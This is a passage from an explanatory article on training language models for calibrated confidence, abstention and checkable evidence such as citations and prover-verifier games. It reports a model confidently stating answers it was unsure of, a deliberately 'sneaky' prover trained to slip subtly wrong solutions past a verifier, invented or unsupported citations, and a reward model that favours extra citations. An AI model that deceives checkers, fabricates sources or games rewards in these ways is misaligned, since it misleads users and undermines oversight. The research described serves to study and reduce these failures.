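Calibration transferred only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training with a right-or-wrong reward. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide to rely on a stated 90%. On unfamiliar topics, the model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the answers were right, had errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24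 on the others. RLCR's advantage over the classifier on this measure is small, although RLCR doesn't need a second model.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on mathematics. Showing a model 500 examples of good reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning reduced its calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

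### Signs of doubt that do not reach the answer

Even without such training, a model's internal activity contains some information about whether it should answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Just before its first word, a model gives every possible next word a score. They compared the highest score among words that begin an abstention with the highest score among all other words. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to abstain if the first score was higher and to answer if the second was higher.

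The models' scores favoured answering more strongly for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models could partly tell them apart. They still leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Typically, about 5% of a model's components strongly influenced the decision. Those that favoured answering acted in the early layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to change the outcome. A small program that used the activity of these components to choose between answering and abstaining was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores.

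Nguyen and colleagues call hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, since training that rewards guessing doesn't teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain. But the unanswerable questions in Nguyen's study had no definite answer or lacked the necessary evidence, so the finding may not extend to facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. Amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold also left unsupported answers largely unchanged, so the weakness of those components cannot be the whole explanation.

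In July 2026, Anthropic reported a similar problem in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. It found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell that the model was unsure.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. They scored a right answer 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale. They tested thresholds (*t*) of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which they had used in reinforcement learning.

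The simpler filter prompts the original model to label its answer "true" or "false" and converts the relative weight it gives the two words into a probability. Terven and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to match how often answers were right on 500 other questions. The stronger filter, the *learned selector*, is a copy of the model that they fine-tuned on 8,000 of the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. They adjusted its probabilities in the same way. Each filter shows an answer only if the probability that it is right is above the threshold.

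The table averages the two thresholds. All the training and adjustment used questions from TriviaQA, so NQ-Open tests transfer to a different set.

| Method | TriviaQA: score per 100 questions | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | NQ-Open: score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 |
| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 |
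| Simpler filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The first row is evidence against the proposal to state thresholds in tests, at least for models without special training. Qwen was told the penalty for a mistake but still answered four out of five questions, and it got 43% of those wrong.

On TriviaQA, the learned selector showed more answers than the simpler filter, and fewer of them were wrong. On NQ-Open, it did worse than a program that never answers. This was partly because the grading required an exact match with a reference answer. Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these brought the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.40, which is too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

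The weak result for reinforcement learning does not contradict TruthRL. Each run trained on only 504 questions, and results varied so much between repetitions that Terven and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. They also note that if every response in a group attempts an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from comparing them. A model must sometimes abstain before it can learn when to abstain, as with Granite on mathematics.

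### How current frontier models behave

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures factual recall with questions from business, health, law, science, software engineering and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The *hallucination rate* is

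$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

This is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led on accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or about 57% (rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%), although only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. The lowest published hallucination rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next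 at 8%, so a low rate evidently doesn't require much knowledge.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented cautious model with much less knowledge. The last three columns show the score per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or none | Hallucination rate | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
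| Cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 48 | 44 | 32 |

A model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left on which it could abstain, so a few wrong guesses produce a high rate. The published net score uses a penalty of 1, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The cautious model would be better for someone who needs 90% certainty. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the question included such a threshold, but we can't tell from these figures.

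Fable 5, an earlier version, showed the same pattern in June 2026, when it had the highest accuracy but ranked 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Newer models do not always abstain more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

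OpenAI reported in August 2026 that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer responses containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*). OpenAI had also tuned the new version to give shorter answers, which leave less room for mistakes, so we can't tell from the figure alone how much of the improvement came from better knowledge, more abstention or saying less.

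## Training answers to carry evidence a reader can check

Developers can train a model to give evidence with its answer, such as a quotation from a source or a solution written in small steps. Evidence makes an answer easier to check, though the answer can still be wrong. When a model only states its confidence or says "I don't know", the reader has to trust its report of what it knows.

### Answers that quote a source

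WebGPT (2021), a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was one of the first systems trained to give evidence a reader can check. It wrote its own search queries, collected short quotations from the pages it found, and cited those quotations to support the claims in its answer. OpenAI trained it on human demonstrations and then on people's preferences between answers.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that supports each answer with one quotation. A program sends the question to Google Search and gives the resulting pages to a 280-billion-parameter model. The model writes an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. While the model is quoting, the program allows only text that appears on the page, so the model can't invent a quotation.

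Raters then decided whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977 and quoted a verse that contains no date. The raters found this answer plausible but unsupported.

Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these ratings, in which raters also marked which of two answers they preferred. They used the model for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many sampled answers. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions come from Google searches, and the others ask for an explanation.

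| | Short questions (115) | Explanations (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best result with selection among 16 or 64 answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |

On short questions, selection without reinforcement learning gave the best result, close to the 83.5% for reference answers with evidence chosen by people. The system also used the reward model's score to decide when to abstain. When it withheld the lowest-scoring 30% of its answers, more than 90% of the remaining short answers and more than 80% of the remaining explanations passed.

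### Supported by the quotation and still false

A quotation can support a wrong answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that firemen burn the houses, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Both questions come from TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on this test plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true, so at least 36.9% were supported but false. The rate would be lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA is designed to draw out false answers.

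Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the quotation format. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must support its answer with a quotation has little to quote for the true one. A model can also cite a study that supports its claim and omit later studies that failed to replicate it. The reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so it couldn't detect important omissions. Menick and colleagues suggest adding an opponent that looks for quotations against the claim, as the honest debater does in hidden-text debates.

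### Solutions that a small model can check

A solution to a mathematics problem has no source to quote, so the evidence is the working. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could check. They call this property *legibility*. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. Training alternates between the two models:

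1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the deceptive role, which the paper calls "sneaky", it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do so.
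3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once should stop working.

The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2. The average is 1, so the first two are 3 and 1 above it. If the first is wrong and the second is right, they earn −3 and +1 in the helpful role, and +3 and −1 in the deceptive role. The two below-average solutions earn −1 in either role.

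Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized correctness (or, in the deceptive role, incorrectness) over persuasion. It worked less well, perhaps because the roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics.

Unlike the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, this method uses the true answers throughout, so it can't replace an answer key. Its verifier also learns during training and sees one solution at a time, with no critique. The method is meant to make solutions easier to check, in the hope that this carries over to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does.

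### What people could check, and the accuracy given up

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, to test whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people to check. They first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

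Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the model was better at mathematics, but its solutions were only about as easy for people to check as the starting model's.

The prover gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at about 60% for the first prover and 80% for the second.

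The deceptive prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and people got worse at spotting them. In one later solution, every calculation is right but an early step misreads the problem. Aliya is 3, and the solution works out "three times as old" as Aliya as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3. The finding that people got worse is tentative because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

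The size of the verifier also matters. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the lost accuracy came from using the same text as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two by training one model to solve problems and then a second, the *translator*, to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer.

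The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single prover trained much as in the original method got only 22.3%, but this gap probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

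A translated solution also may not show how the solver reached its answer. GopherCite's quotations likewise support a claim without recording why the model made it. This matters little for checking whether an answer is right, but more for predicting whether the model will be right next time.

### Rewarding support without showing it

Recent training methods often reward a model for making supported claims without requiring it to show the support. An example is *From Refuse to Richness*, whose strict reward for answers with no unsupported sentence reduced coverage. When Wang and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, the share of fully supported answers from their small Qwen model fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. They then combined the two:

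$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,w$$

Here *G* is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, *C* measures coverage of a checklist written for the question, and *w* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. With this combined reward, the share of fully supported answers rose to 27.3% and coverage rose from 0.459 to 0.499. The strict reward improved support much more, but it lowered the model's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%.

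A reward can also be based on evidence too crude to show readers. In Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Math and Code*, a program finds the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often they appear near each other in Wikipedia. A hand check of 700 sentences found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Training with these counts and a reward for correct final answers made all six tested models more accurate on all five sets of questions. It took less than a fifth as long as four other factuality methods.

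But the count doesn't measure how the two names are related. The false claim "Mary I was the daughter of Anne Boleyn" could score well, because the two women often appear in the same passages. The reader of the final answer sees neither the counts nor a source.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist, may not say what the answer claims, or may say it and be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two problems with 950 questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming, where the researchers checked for invented software packages and functions. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

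A judge model then searched for each cited source, read its full text where possible, including PDFs, and gave separate verdicts on whether the source was real and whether it supported the claim. In one example, an answer cited the real SimpleQA paper but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

The table shows the results on research questions as percentages of the claims checked. A claim fails if either verdict is negative, so the total minus the first column is the share of claims whose source is real but does not support them.

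| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source, claim unsupported | Total failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| The same with web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| The same with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Web search eliminated most cases of missing sources. It halved the unsupported claims for Opus but left them almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. Fan, Delsad and colleagues think the models differ because GPT-5.2 cites more research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open from the search results, while Opus cites more encyclopedias. In law, search did not help GPT-5.2, with 33.5% of claims failing without it and 35.6% with it.

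Mistakes also persisted through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the rates are probably out of date. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with people 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real, but 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question.

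Google's FACTS Grounding test checks only for the second failure. It gives the model a document and tests whether the answer stays within it, so the model can't invent a source and isn't penalized for errors in the document. Google's own model leads the wider FACTS leaderboard, which Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* treats as a reason for caution. The article credits Google with keeping some questions private and accepting models from other companies, but warns that test conditions are tidier than newsroom work.

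Neither test measures the third failure. GopherCite also accepted whatever pages the search returned. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved sources would not solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every subject.

### Whether readers use the evidence

GopherCite's raters and Kirchner's contractors were paid to check every answer. Their results show how well people can check evidence when that is their job, but provide little evidence of how often ordinary readers open a source.

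Checking an answer properly takes time. The two postgraduates who checked 120 claims for HalluHard needed about ten hours, or five minutes per claim, because they first had to understand the papers. Few readers would spend that long checking an answer they requested to save time. Checking also doesn't guarantee a better verdict. People who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

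Checking a few citations gives a reader little protection. Suppose three of an answer's ten cited claims fail, which is about the rate for Opus with web search. A reader who checks two at random has a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then trust the other eight.

The quickest check is whether the source exists, but this catches a smaller share of failures once a model can search the web. In the HalluHard results on research questions, it would have caught 37% of GPT-5.2's failing claims when the model had no web search, but only 12% when it did. For Opus, the share falls from 46% to 24%. Search makes citations more reliable overall, but readers who trust an answer because its links work will miss most of the remaining errors.

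Naboulsi's simple scoring model gave higher scores to answers with more citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. If the people who rate answers do the same, a model can earn more reward by adding citations than by making sure they support its claims. Developers can reduce this incentive by having raters or a program compare each claim with its source before the answer earns any reward. They need to use the source itself, because a quotation the model selected may leave out a passage that contradicts the claim.
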